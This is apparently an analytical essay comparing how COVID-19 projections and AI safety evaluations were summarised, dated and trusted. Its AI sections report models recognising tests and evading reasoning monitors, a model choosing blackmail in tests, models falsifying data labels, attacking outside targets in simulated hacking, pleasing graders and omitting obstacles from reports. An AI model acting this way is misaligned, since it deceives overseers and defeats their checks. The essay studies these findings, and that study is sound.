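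As with the 23,000 deaths, most of the simplification happened before a journalist wrote anything. But the Commerce Department had a stronger motive to simplify than the Inquiry, which wanted a short summary. The department promotes American industry and was announcing that American products had won. That doesn't make CAISI's measurements wrong, and the detailed findings were public for anyone who read on.

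### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 together with a smaller model, Sol. Its launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that both models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. The post also disclosed that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, greatly reduced the problem.

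The launch post deserves some credit for reporting a specific failure from the system card. But the system card contains two further findings that affect how much weight the reassuring ones deserve. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both findings in his review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

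If the new model recognises tests more often, its equal scores are weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. An official would need both findings to see this, just as a reader of the 23,000 figure needed the range and the scenario's definition.

A label can leave out a condition that its number depends on. For example, the outside testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, had a "hallucination rate" of 59% on a test of factual knowledge. This is the share of questions on which the model guessed, out of those it could not answer correctly, but most people would take it to mean that 59% of its answers were false. Suppose, to invent a score, that the model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. It then guesses wrongly on 236 of the other 400 and gives no answer to the remaining 164. About 28% of the answers it gives (236 of 836)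 are false, which is still high but about half of 59%.

### What can stay secret

These comparisons are possible because the detailed findings are public. Private briefings to ministers are much harder to check. Hallett could compare Vallance's notes and SAGE's minutes with what ministers said on television because a statutory inquiry can demand documents, and even then it took more than five years. No inquiry has yet compared private advice on AI with what ministers said in public.

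The case for secrecy is stronger in AI than it was for SAGE. A paper on the likely effect of closing schools gives nobody the means to do harm. A report on a model's biological abilities might include a working laboratory method, and a report on its safeguards might explain how to get round them. Publishing test questions can also put them in later models' training data.

Outside scrutiny matters for the same reason, since mistakes in these findings would do the most harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, describes AI developers as opaque in key areas and recommends "trust but verify". It calls for developers to publish more about their safety practices and pre-release testing, for whistleblowers to be protected, and for outside evaluators to have legal protection so that they can check companies'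 claims.

Much of what goes missing between a technical report and a headline would be safe to publish. An attacker usually gains little from learning how many attempts the testers made, whether they had switched the safeguards off, how wide the uncertainty interval was or whether a reviewer disagreed. A government could withhold the dangerous method and still release those details with its conclusion. But if testers disclose that a model failed a dangerous task in only ten attempts, a determined attacker might infer that a hundred are worth trying. In such cases, independent experts with security clearance could check the full report and state publicly whether the official summary matches it. The public would have to trust those experts, but would no longer depend entirely on the people who wrote the summary.

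## Results that change behaviour or go out of date

A summary that keeps every range and condition can still mislead somebody who reads it a few months later. The epidemic may have turned out milder because people acted on the warning, or the developer may have replaced the AI model that the evaluators tested.

### When a warning prevents what it predicts

Suppose a town has 1,000 new cases a day, and the number doubles every five days. A modeller forecasts 8,000 cases for day 15. The forecast frightens people into cutting their contacts on day five, and cases level off at 2,000. (The example ignores the delay between infection and a test result.)

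| Day | Forecast | People respond on day five | Growth was about to stop anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 15 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

By day 15 the forecast looks four times too high. In the last column the forecast was a false alarm, perhaps because the growth came from a festival that ended on day five. The case counts are the same either way, so we can't tell from them whether the warning worked.

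A comparison with a similar town that never heard the warning would help. If that town's cases reached 8,000, the warning probably worked. But such towns are hard to find when everybody follows the same national news.

Phone location data and surveys of people's contacts show whether behaviour changed, when and by how much. In the simple model from the first section, with a five-day infectious period, R is about 1.7 when cases double every five days. People would have to cut their contacts by 41% to bring R down to 1. If a survey shows a drop of about that size on day five, that drop explains why cases levelled off. If the drop is only 10%, cases should still have reached about 5,700 by day 15, so most of the error must have another cause.

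Modellers can also rerun the original model with the contacts people actually had. If it gives about 2,000 cases, the model was probably sound and only its assumption about behaviour was wrong. They should keep the other inputs unchanged, because with hindsight they could easily adjust a few until the answer fits. Even a successful rerun doesn't show that the forecast caused the response, since people may have stayed at home because their neighbours were ill.

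### Why not forecast the response too?

A modeller could try to allow for the effect of publishing the forecast. Suppose, for simplicity, that for every 1,000 cases by which the published forecast exceeds 2,000, people become frightened enough to prevent 1,000 cases.

| Published forecast for day 15 | Actual cases on day 15 |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 8,000 | 2,000 |

Only the forecast of 5,000 comes true, but publishing it leaves the town with 3,000 more cases a day than publishing 8,000 would have. Anyone who judges modellers only on accuracy would therefore prefer the forecast that leads to the worse outcome. A scenario projection avoids this dilemma, because "8,000 if nobody changes their behaviour" can be correct whatever people do next.

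Most COVID-19 models, including most of those behind the American case forecasts, held behaviour fixed or let it change only when policy did. This simplification was understandable, but it made the models likely to miss a wave's turning point.

### The July 2021 reopening

In February 2021 the UK government published a plan to lift England's restrictions in four steps. The last step, set for 21 June, would remove all limits on social contact. By May the Delta variant was spreading. Ferguson says early modelling showed that reopening on 21 June could cause a wave of hospital admissions at least as large as the previous winter's. On 14 June the government postponed the last step by four weeks and shortened the gap between vaccine doses. Ferguson's team later estimated that the delay had cut peak admissions to about a third of what they would have been.

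If that estimate is right, the warning prevented the outcome it projected, as intended. But the estimate comes from a model run by one of the teams that gave the warning, and nobody can observe what a June reopening would have done.

The better-known wrong projection came with the reopening on 19 July. UK cases had risen from under 2,000 a day in mid-May to more than 60,000. Imperial and SPI-M-O both projected that cases would pass 100,000 a day within a week or two, which led to Ferguson's "almost inevitable" remark. Instead, cases fell for two weeks and then stayed at about 25,000 a day from the start of August.

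This time the warning did not start the fall in cases, which began straight after Ferguson's interview. People usually test positive several days after they catch the virus, so infections must already have been falling when he spoke.

Ferguson offers two possible explanations. The European football championship may have increased contact between people in June and early July, in which case the projections extrapolated from a temporary surge. The NHS app also sent isolation notices to very large numbers of people in July (the "pingdemic"). It sent more notices because more people were infected, so it would have slowed the epidemic whatever the modellers had forecast. Two national infection surveys showed the same pattern as the case counts, so a change in who came forward for testing can't explain it.

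Neither explanation accounts for the next five months, when cases stayed on a high plateau. No SPI-M-O group had predicted this plateau, which required immunity and social contact to balance almost exactly. The modellers still had no definitive explanation when Ferguson wrote his statement in 2023. One clue comes from a survey of social contacts, which found that, throughout the pandemic, people were slow to return to their old habits after restrictions ended. A model that assumed a quick return would forecast too many cases.

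### Israel's three models

The Israeli government relied on three modelling teams. *The role of models as a decision-making support tool* (Niv-Yagoda, Barnea and Rubinshtein Zilberman, 2022) compared the teams' published figures with what happened in five waves. In the first wave, one team projected 46,772 deaths and the other two gave a range of 8,600 to 21,600. Israel locked down on 17 March 2020, and 289 people died.

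Niv-Yagoda and colleagues think public behaviour explains part of the gap. In their view, frightening early reports led people to follow the restrictions closely, and the projected steep rises did not come. They did not use contact data or rerun the models, so they can't estimate how much of the gap behaviour explains.

One team's projections for the second wave suggest that behaviour was not the only problem. The team projected a peak of 7,500 to 9,200 cases a day, and the actual peak was 9,051. But it projected too many critically ill patients (820, against 495 at the peak) and too few deaths (1,600, against 2,596). If people's caution had caused these errors, the team would have projected too many cases as well, so its assumptions about the disease itself were probably wrong.

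### A safeguard that removed the evidence

AI developers can also prevent the event that would have confirmed a warning. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and also uses separate programs, called classifiers, to block them. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening, though comparable early versions of previous models had refused more often. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

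Anyone who tests the updated version won't find the problem, and might think the warning was a false alarm. If OpenAI keeps the early version, evaluators can give it the same requests again and compare its answers with those of the updated one. Epidemiologists can't make the equivalent comparison, because they can't rerun the summer of 2021 with a June reopening.

Such a comparison would show what the model would do, but not how much harm the fix prevented. Versions with all the safeguards on refused throughout the testing, so an attacker would also have had to get past the classifiers. The fix may have prevented an attack, or it may have had no effect. SecureBio's public account at least records that the weakness existed. If testers warn a developer privately and the developer acts on the warning, outsiders may see only a model that behaves well.

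### Training towards a published test

Once a test is public, a developer can train a model to do well on it, even without cheating or copying the questions. If engineers try ten training methods and keep the one with the highest score, they are partly selecting for a method that happens to suit that test.

A new test of the same skill can show this. In the invented figures below, both tests were equally hard for the model before training.

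| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Published test | 60% | 85% |
| New, unpublished test | 60% | 66% |

The published score rose by 25 points, but the score on new questions rose by only six. Somebody who saw only the published score would think the skill had improved about four times as much as it had.

The mistake could be more serious with a safety test. A developer might train a model until it never blackmails anyone in the well-known scenario about an executive's affair. The model might have learned not to blackmail people, or only to behave well in similar stories.

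There is some evidence that models learn to please their graders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but that most user feedback was negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more work to do to make its new models nice to work with. But users may simply have disliked qualities that no test measures. In its system card for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored increased slightly during training, by amounts that varied between datasets. Neither finding shows that OpenAI trained a model towards a particular safety test.

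The comparison with epidemics is only partial. A public warning can achieve its aim of reducing the number of people who fall ill, whereas training an AI model towards a test can improve its score without reducing the danger.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, whereas a virus spreads the same way whether or not anybody models it. Evaluators can keep a test secret to stop developers from training towards it, but a model may still detect that the situation is artificial.

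This was already a practical problem in 2025. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found low rates of deception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), Apollo couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness was partly responsible. Anthropic said it still considered the model safe, but called this awareness an "urgent sign" that its tests had to become more realistic. In Anthropic's own tests that year, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail far more often when it concluded that the situation was real.

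Evaluators usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by looking for remarks about testing in the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI published several such measurements in September 2026.

| Model | Setting | Runs in which the reasoning mentioned a test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, same effort setting | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |
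| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated office work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated office work | 9.6% |
| Several models | The original office work | 0.76% |

For the simulated work, OpenAI took real tasks its employees had given its Codex agent and had each model continue from the same point with simulated tools. The much lower rates suggest that realistic tests help. The last row shows that models occasionally suspect a test when there isn't one.

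The trend seems to be continuing, since the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz infers that, unless OpenAI changes course, future versions will always detect when they are being tested. That may turn out to be true, but an increase from one version to the next doesn't establish it.

### How much awareness could hide

If a model recognises a share a of its test runs, then:

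observed misbehaviour = a × (rate in recognised runs) + (1 − a) × (rate in the other runs)

In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it recognises the test. Its misbehaviour rate in the other runs is then the observed rate divided by (1 − a), where a is the share of runs in which it recognises the test. That is twice the observed rate if a is 50%, and 100 times the observed rate if a is 99%.

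In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Astra recognised 50.6% of its runs as tests and falsified no labels in those, its rate in the others would still be only 0.34%. Awareness could explain the whole improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol only if Astra had recognised more than 99% of its runs.

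So either Astra's behaviour really had improved on this kind of task, perhaps because it was trained on similar ones, or the model recognised nearly every run as a test, mostly without writing that it did. The second explanation is possible because OpenAI found that Astra often writes shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes almost none, so a search of its reasoning could miss much of this recognition. Apollo, which had three days for testing, said the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

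Across 54,218 simulated office tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. To check whether awareness of being tested explained the improvement, OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. The reduction was then about 57%, so awareness that the models expressed in writing doesn't explain the improvement. The check can't detect awareness they didn't express.

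Critics have raised the same doubt about another of OpenAI's results. In that test, the model is given very hard hacking problems and could steal the answers by breaking into a separate system it has no permission to touch. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Astra may have left that system alone because it recognised the trap. OpenAI's data give this only limited support. Astra reasoned about the test a good deal, but mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, while GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about how the trap worked.

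### When awareness makes a model look worse

A model may take risks in a test because it treats everything in it as simulated, although people usually worry that it will behave too well. The UK AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked outside targets, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions explicitly prohibited internet use, it attacked outside targets in two of 500 runs.

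Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the targets are fake, these results are much weaker evidence of what it would do in real use. But a model that is reckless only when it believes it is in a simulation is still dangerous if it sometimes holds that belief wrongly. The institute pointed out that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before taking actions outside their instructions.

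A model's rate of evaluation awareness doesn't show whether its good behaviour is genuine or hides bad intentions. When a model reasons about being tested, OpenAI suggests treating the results much like those from tests that leaked into its training data.

Evaluators can at least find out which tests models recognise most easily. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that measures how well each model distinguishes transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and how obvious each test is. Evaluators could then replace the most obvious tests, although later models may recognise tests that current models do not.

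### How quickly results expire

New variants repeatedly made COVID-19 projections obsolete. The American hub's scenarios lasted 22 weeks on average before an unforeseen variant made them out of date. In Britain, modelling for the July 2020 worst case suggested more than 64,000 hospital deaths between September 2020 and March 2021 if R stayed above 1 from December. The UK recorded 85,000 deaths linked to COVID-19 in that period. Ferguson attributes part of the difference to Alpha, a more transmissible and more severe variant that scientists detected only in December.

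For AI, the most obvious cause of expiry is a better model. With time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, the best models' horizon grows over m months by a factor of:

2^(m / 3.6)

| Age of the figure | How many times longer the best current horizon would be |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 10 |

An official who relies on a six-month-old figure for what AI can do will underestimate the best models by a factor of about three. Evaluators would have to repeat the measurement about every two months to keep the error below a factor of 1.5. The old figure may still be accurate for the model METR tested.

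A model's score can change when somebody gives the same model better tools. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, with the software that the benchmark's makers normally use to run models. With OpenAI's own software, which lets the model keep its earlier reasoning between steps, it scored 99.9%. According to the software developer Simon Willison, the higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. An evaluation of the first setup would have been badly out of date as soon as users had access to the second.

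### Dates, versions and triggers for retesting

The subject of a report can change quickly. In 2026, OpenAI published four documents about its models in less than 11 weeks. It released its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covered another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, followed on 26 October, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November.

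The documents name the models and carry dates, and the GPT-6.2 card has a change log. These details matter even for a single model. On 9 September OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card to clarify that one measure counted only what the model wrote in its reasoning, and removed a chart to reduce confusion. Anyone who saved the original six days earlier would still have the chart. SecureBio gives the dates of its tests and describes the versions it used, so readers can tell that the worrying result came from an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

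A date shows how old a result is, but readers also need to know what would make it invalid. England's 2021 reopening plan listed the conditions that could change it. The government set the steps five weeks apart and would take each one only if the vaccine rollout was on schedule, the vaccines worked well enough, infections and hospital admissions stayed low, and no new variant had changed the assessment of the risk. Modellers updated their projections at each step. Public health officials classed Delta as a variant of concern on 6 May, and the government postponed the last step in June. The response was slow, and phrases such as "sufficiently high" gave ministers a lot of discretion, but everybody knew in advance that a new variant would lead the government to reconsider.

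OpenAI has made a vaguer commitment of this kind. After finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessors', OpenAI said it would not accept further deterioration "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not specify the limit, so outsiders can't tell when a new model has crossed it.

A trigger matters most when evaluators rate a risk as low mainly because the model isn't very capable, as METR did for Anthropic's July models. A government could ask that any such rating specify the model version and tools it covers, and that it expire when the developer adds major new tools or when the best time horizon doubles. At the current pace, the horizon would double in less than four months.

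## How stated uncertainty and visible errors affect trust

Officials and scientists sometimes leave out ranges and caveats because they fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust. In most experiments that have tested this, giving a plain numerical range reduced trust very little. Being visibly wrong can reduce it much more, particularly if the speaker had sounded certain.

### Ranges and vague caveats

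*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on how stating uncertainty affects trust. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperatures. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest saw the figure with a vague caveat that there was "some uncertainty" and the number might be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the writers of the report it came from.

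| What people read | Trust in the number (out of 7) | Trust in the writers (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and vague caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically clear difference, while the caveat lowered trust in the number by a full point.

The researchers then pooled their four online experiments, which had 4,249 participants. They expressed the effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). The range lowered trust in the number by d = 0.15 and the caveat by d = 0.55. If ratings follow a bell curve, an average person who saw only the number would trust it more than did about 56% of those who saw the range and 71% of those who read the caveat. The caveat also slightly lowered trust in the source (d = 0.21), but the range had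 almost no effect on it.

Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, since someone who learns that an unemployment figure could be off by 70,000 should rely on it a little less. A loss of trust in the source is more worrying, because it penalises statisticians for being honest about uncertainty.

Adding only the word "estimated" did not lower readers' trust, but it didn't make them consider the figure less certain either. In one experiment, writing a range as "116,000 (±99,000)" lowered trust in the number, but writing the same range as "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not. A later experiment on migration figures found no such difference.

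The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of a real article saw the unemployment rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%" or as an estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 people who answered a short survey, trust in the number, the statisticians and the journalist was about the same whichever version they had read. But these people already thought highly of the statisticians, so the result may not apply to people who distrust official figures.

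### Ranges that readers overlook

A range can preserve trust because people pay little attention to it. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues doubled the range's width for some people and halved it for others, but this had no clear effect on how uncertain people thought the number was.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) got a similar result with COVID-19 deaths in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In May 2020 they gave 2,309 people in the UK either the average number of deaths a day in the past week or a projection for the coming week. The projection was 591 deaths a day, and some people also saw its range of 371 to 1,081. Seeing the range did not reduce their trust in the number or its source. However, they considered the number no more uncertain than people who saw only 591 did, even though the top of the range was almost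 twice as high. A hospital manager who read the projection that way would have prepared for far too narrow a range of outcomes.

The same team's larger study, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, did find that stating uncertainty slightly lowered trust. It tested an estimate that 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, with a range of 10% to 34%. Giving the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven. A vague caveat lowered it by 0.26 points and, unlike the range, also reduced trust in the source.

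An average effect on trust near zero can also hide opposite reactions. The 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that, in earlier studies of environmental health risks, ranges made a government seem honest and competent to 25% to 49% of participants, but dishonest and incompetent to 8% to 20%.

These experiments expressed uncertainty in sentences, but many people saw COVID-19 forecasts as charts. Kerr and colleagues caution that uncertainty shown visually might have different effects. The review describes one relevant study, in which small focus groups looked at a line graph of the benefits of breast cancer screening. The confidence interval confused women in the less-educated groups and made them trust the information less, while women in the more-educated groups tended to accept it. This is thin evidence about pandemic forecasts, but still a reason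 to test a chart on its intended audience before broadcasting it.

### Death projections in the United States

*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 American adults in May and June 2020. People who saw an estimate of future COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

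This seems to contradict the British result. Kerr and colleagues found the same pattern for past and projected deaths in the UK, so the difference is probably not because people react differently to uncertainty about the future. Nationality alone is also unlikely to explain it, because the 702 Americans in their 12-country study lost about as much trust in the number as people elsewhere.

Kreps and Kriner also asked about scientists in general, whereas the British team asked about the people who had produced one particular number. By May 2020 American politicians were arguing about the models, so a range may have reminded respondents of that dispute. Some earlier studies suggest that very wide ranges reduce trust more than narrow ones. The two teams' studies differed in several of these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

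Kreps and Kriner also tested what happens when politicians attack the models. Reading that some Democratic governors had questioned the models' accuracy made people less supportive of science. The same sentence about Republican governors did little to reduce support, and increased it among Democrats. Kriner's explanation is that people expected Republicans to criticise the models and so ignored the criticism, but were surprised to hear it from a Democrat.

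Cornell's press release, *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), reports that a dismissive quotation from Andrew Cuomo, then New York's Democratic governor, reduced support for using models to guide reopening by 13%. The release doesn't specify whether this is a relative drop, which would take support from, say, 60% to about 52%, or a drop in percentage points, which would take it to 47%.

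By contrast, alarming messages, like an article in The Atlantic that called Georgia's reopening an "experiment in human sacrifice", raised support for using models by 21%. The increase was mainly among people with less knowledge of science. Kreps and Kriner warn that such gains may shrink or reverse if the projections later change.

A journalist distorted their advice when summarising it. In the PsyPost article *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models*, Dolan (2020) wrote that Kreps thought scientists should avoid the subject of uncertainty altogether, but then quoted her as saying that they should acknowledge that models are simplifications. In the Cornell release, she said that leaders could admit uncertainty without undermining confidence in science.

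### Wrong after sounding certain

The experiments described so far measured trust before anyone knew whether the number was right. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports a November 2020 experiment that also measured trust after participants learned that the announced figure was too high. It asked 328 people in the UK to imagine a government representative announcing a new COVID-19 vaccine. Half read that the vaccine was 60% effective and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The other half read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that restrictions might end. Everyone then learned that the most reliable research put the figure closer to 40%.

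Both groups trusted the representative equally at first, although the researchers had expected the uncertain announcement to be less popular. After the contradiction, trust fell in both groups, but further among people who had heard the confident version (d = 0.34). Their intention to get vaccinated also fell further.

The true figure of 40% was outside the stated range, so both announcements were wrong. Admitting uncertainty reduced the damage to trust but did not prevent it, and the contradiction had a much larger effect than the choice of wording. We can't tell how much of the reduction came from the range, because the uncertain version also gave a reason for the uncertainty and made weaker promises. A range alone might have protected the speaker less.

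A government's reversal can reduce trust in its later figures. In early April 2020, Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey showed 1,900 Americans the CDC's latest projection of coronavirus deaths. Some participants first saw reminders that President Trump had previously played down the threat. They trusted the government less than the others did, and were less likely to change their own estimate of deaths in response to the projection, even though it came from the CDC and not the president.

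Yet when asked directly, many people say they welcome a change of advice. In a UK survey of 504 adults by McCabe and Donnelly (2023), *Public awareness of and opinions on the use of mathematical transmission modelling*, 44% said they trusted government advice more when it changed because of new scientific evidence, and 13% said they trusted it less. The survey question gave a good reason for the change, whereas the reminders about Trump did not, and this may account for much of the difference. One respondent wrote that they would have more trust "as long as sources are quoted".

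If so, a modeller who revises a projection should show which new data changed it. Larsen and Kraay (2024) recommend this in their commentary, *Transparent transmission models for informing public health policy*. The idea fits the survey answers, but they did not test it.

### What people say and what they do

Most of these findings are ratings that people gave a minute or two after reading a few lines, so they may not reflect lasting trust or predict behaviour. Someone whose trust falls from 4.5 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale can still stay at home and book a vaccination, and someone who gives a polite answer can still ignore the advice. Participants in Batteux and colleagues' experiment reported whether they would accept a hypothetical vaccine, so nobody could check their answers against what they did.

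A single experiment also leaves out repetition. A viewer in 2020 might have seen a hundred forecasts, along with newspaper columns mocking the ones that failed. A 0.1-point loss of trust each time could add up, or people could stop reacting after the first few.

Researchers can study behaviour more directly when a forecast changes for reasons unrelated to what people are doing. Peralta and Scott used the frequent, unpredictable revisions to IHME's death forecasts, together with data on people's movements, to separate the effect of projected deaths from that of current deaths. This design avoids asking people for their opinions, but it doesn't establish why they change their behaviour. People who go out less after a forecast rises may trust the forecasters, or they may be following a new order from a governor who trusts them.

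### Trust in models and trust in governments

McCabe and Donnelly surveyed two samples in July 2021. They recruited one through a commercial panel designed to resemble the UK population, and the other (202 people) through a link shared on Twitter, mostly by accounts connected with research. Both groups rated how reliable transmission models were when used in public health policy, giving separate ratings for the periods before and during the pandemic. They also rated their trust in government advice.

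| | Panel, before | Panel, during | Twitter, before | Twitter, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reliability of models (1 to 10) | 6.3 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| High trust in government health advice | 26% | 17% | 32% | 9% |
| No trust in it whatsoever | 10% | 25% | 10% | 38% |

The models' reputation held up or improved while the government's fell. Many respondents made this distinction themselves, and one wrote that they had trusted the scientists but not the politicians. Several said they had lost trust because ministers put political and economic priorities first or did not listen to scientists. So falling trust in official health advice in a poll doesn't necessarily mean that people have rejected the modellers' work.

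The two kinds of trust are still connected. People who trusted the government's advice more also tended to rate the models as more reliable, and Rafkin and colleagues' experiment suggests that distrust of a politician can lead people to distrust a projection.

McCabe and Donnelly's data can't show what caused the changes. Respondents gave both sets of answers in the same sitting, so the "before" figures depend on what they remembered from at least 16 months earlier. Only 27% of the panel said they had known before the pandemic that models informed policy, so many were rating something they hadn't known about at the time. The question on trust also offered only high, moderate and none as answers, so anyone with a little trust left had to choose between moderate and none, and one respondent complained about this.

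The survey's timing also favoured the modellers. The panel answered between 7 and 9 July 2021, after the criticism of the October 2020 chart. Less than two weeks later, cases began to fall instead of passing 100,000 a day, and the argument over Omicron came five months after the survey. The models might have scored lower if the survey had been repeated in early 2022.

In the Twitter sample, 26% of respondents thought the models had become less reliable, compared with 15% of the panel. The Twitter respondents were more sceptical even though they were three times as likely to work in research and nearly all of them knew about the models' role. A modeller who judged public opinion by replies on social media would have thought it more hostile than it was.

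A high average rating for the models did not protect scientists from the abuse and threats that Whitty described to the Covid inquiry. About 2% of the panel gave the models the lowest possible score, which would be around a million people if the panel represented all UK adults. If one in a thousand of them sent a single threat, a small group of scientists would receive a thousand threats. Most people with a low opinion of models threaten nobody, and some of the abuse may have come from anger about lockdowns rather than about any error in a model. But the government could lose expert advisers because of such abuse without any change in average public trust.

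### Health agencies after the pandemic

Officials who worked with the models had more specific complaints. For *Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling*, Crouch, Allen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people at three state and six local health departments in Montana, Utah and Washington. All had some experience using a model or forecast in their work.

Some interviewees found pandemic models unusable because the predictions were inaccurate or inconsistent. Developers had hurriedly adapted models meant for chronic conditions, and local departments tried them without success. The interviewers found that this left a general scepticism about modelling that continued after the pandemic. An informatics specialist at a state department thought that policymakers did not trust forecasts much, mostly because they were unfamiliar with them. The specialist also thought they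 were right not to, because COVID-19 forecasts were still not very good.

Small case counts explain part of the problem. Suppose a rural county averages four cases a week, and a perfect model predicts four. If cases occur independently, the actual number will be two or fewer, or eight or more, in almost three weeks out of ten. Local staff will often see a forecast that is wrong by at least a factor of two, even though no better forecast was possible. Real cases cluster, which makes the errors larger. Combining several counties produces steadier forecasts, but they no longer describe the individual county that needs them.

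These officials' scepticism may be a reasonable response to poor forecasts rather than a failure of communication. The Forecast Hub's intervals for case numbers had been far too narrow during some waves, so they didn't deserve full trust. Crouch and colleagues recommend testing models on local data and involving health departments from the start, which should increase trust only in models that work. Their sample is small and comes from three western states, and the interviews were meant to guide a CDC-funded centre that builds such models. The interviews can't show how common this distrust is across the country, but they do show that bad forecasts can cause a lasting loss of trust among professionals.

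### Warnings about AI without visible harm

None of these experiments used AI evaluations, so applying their results to AI is an inference. The nearest equivalent of the vague caveat is a developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, without giving a number or range. If people react to this as they did to the caveat about unemployment figures, it would reduce trust more than a stated range would. But readers may treat a company's risk assessment quite differently from an official statistic, and a civil servant who reads such assessments every month may react differently from a survey panel.

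The policy writer Anton Leicht is more worried about what happens after the warning. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written soon after OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, he argued that new models increasingly came with alarming test results that had no effect on their release, and that each case taught people they could safely ignore the next one. He called this "normalization of inaction".

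Leicht thinks evaluators face a dilemma. If their results show that current models are seriously dangerous, releasing them is a scandal and evaluators should be demanding a halt. If the results only indicate where the technology is heading, which he considers more likely, the dramatic language is exaggerated and gives people a reason to dismiss later warnings. He imagines opponents of regulation saying in a future debate that evaluators also worried about o1, that OpenAI released it anyway, and that nothing bad happened.

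Test results now affect releases, which weakens Leicht's claim that they have no consequences. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because of its biology tests, and OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio reported a problem in an early version. In both cases, however, the company still released the model.

A harmless release is also only weak evidence against a warning if the warning was about a small risk. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that an evaluator's warnings are informative and a 50% chance that they are worthless because the models are harmless. After a run of harmless releases, the official's confidence in the evaluator depends on the probability of harm that the evaluator gave.

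| What the official took each warning to mean | After 1 harmless release | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5% chance of serious harm | 49% | 46% | 37% |
| An 80% chance of serious harm | 17% | 0.8% | Almost 0% |

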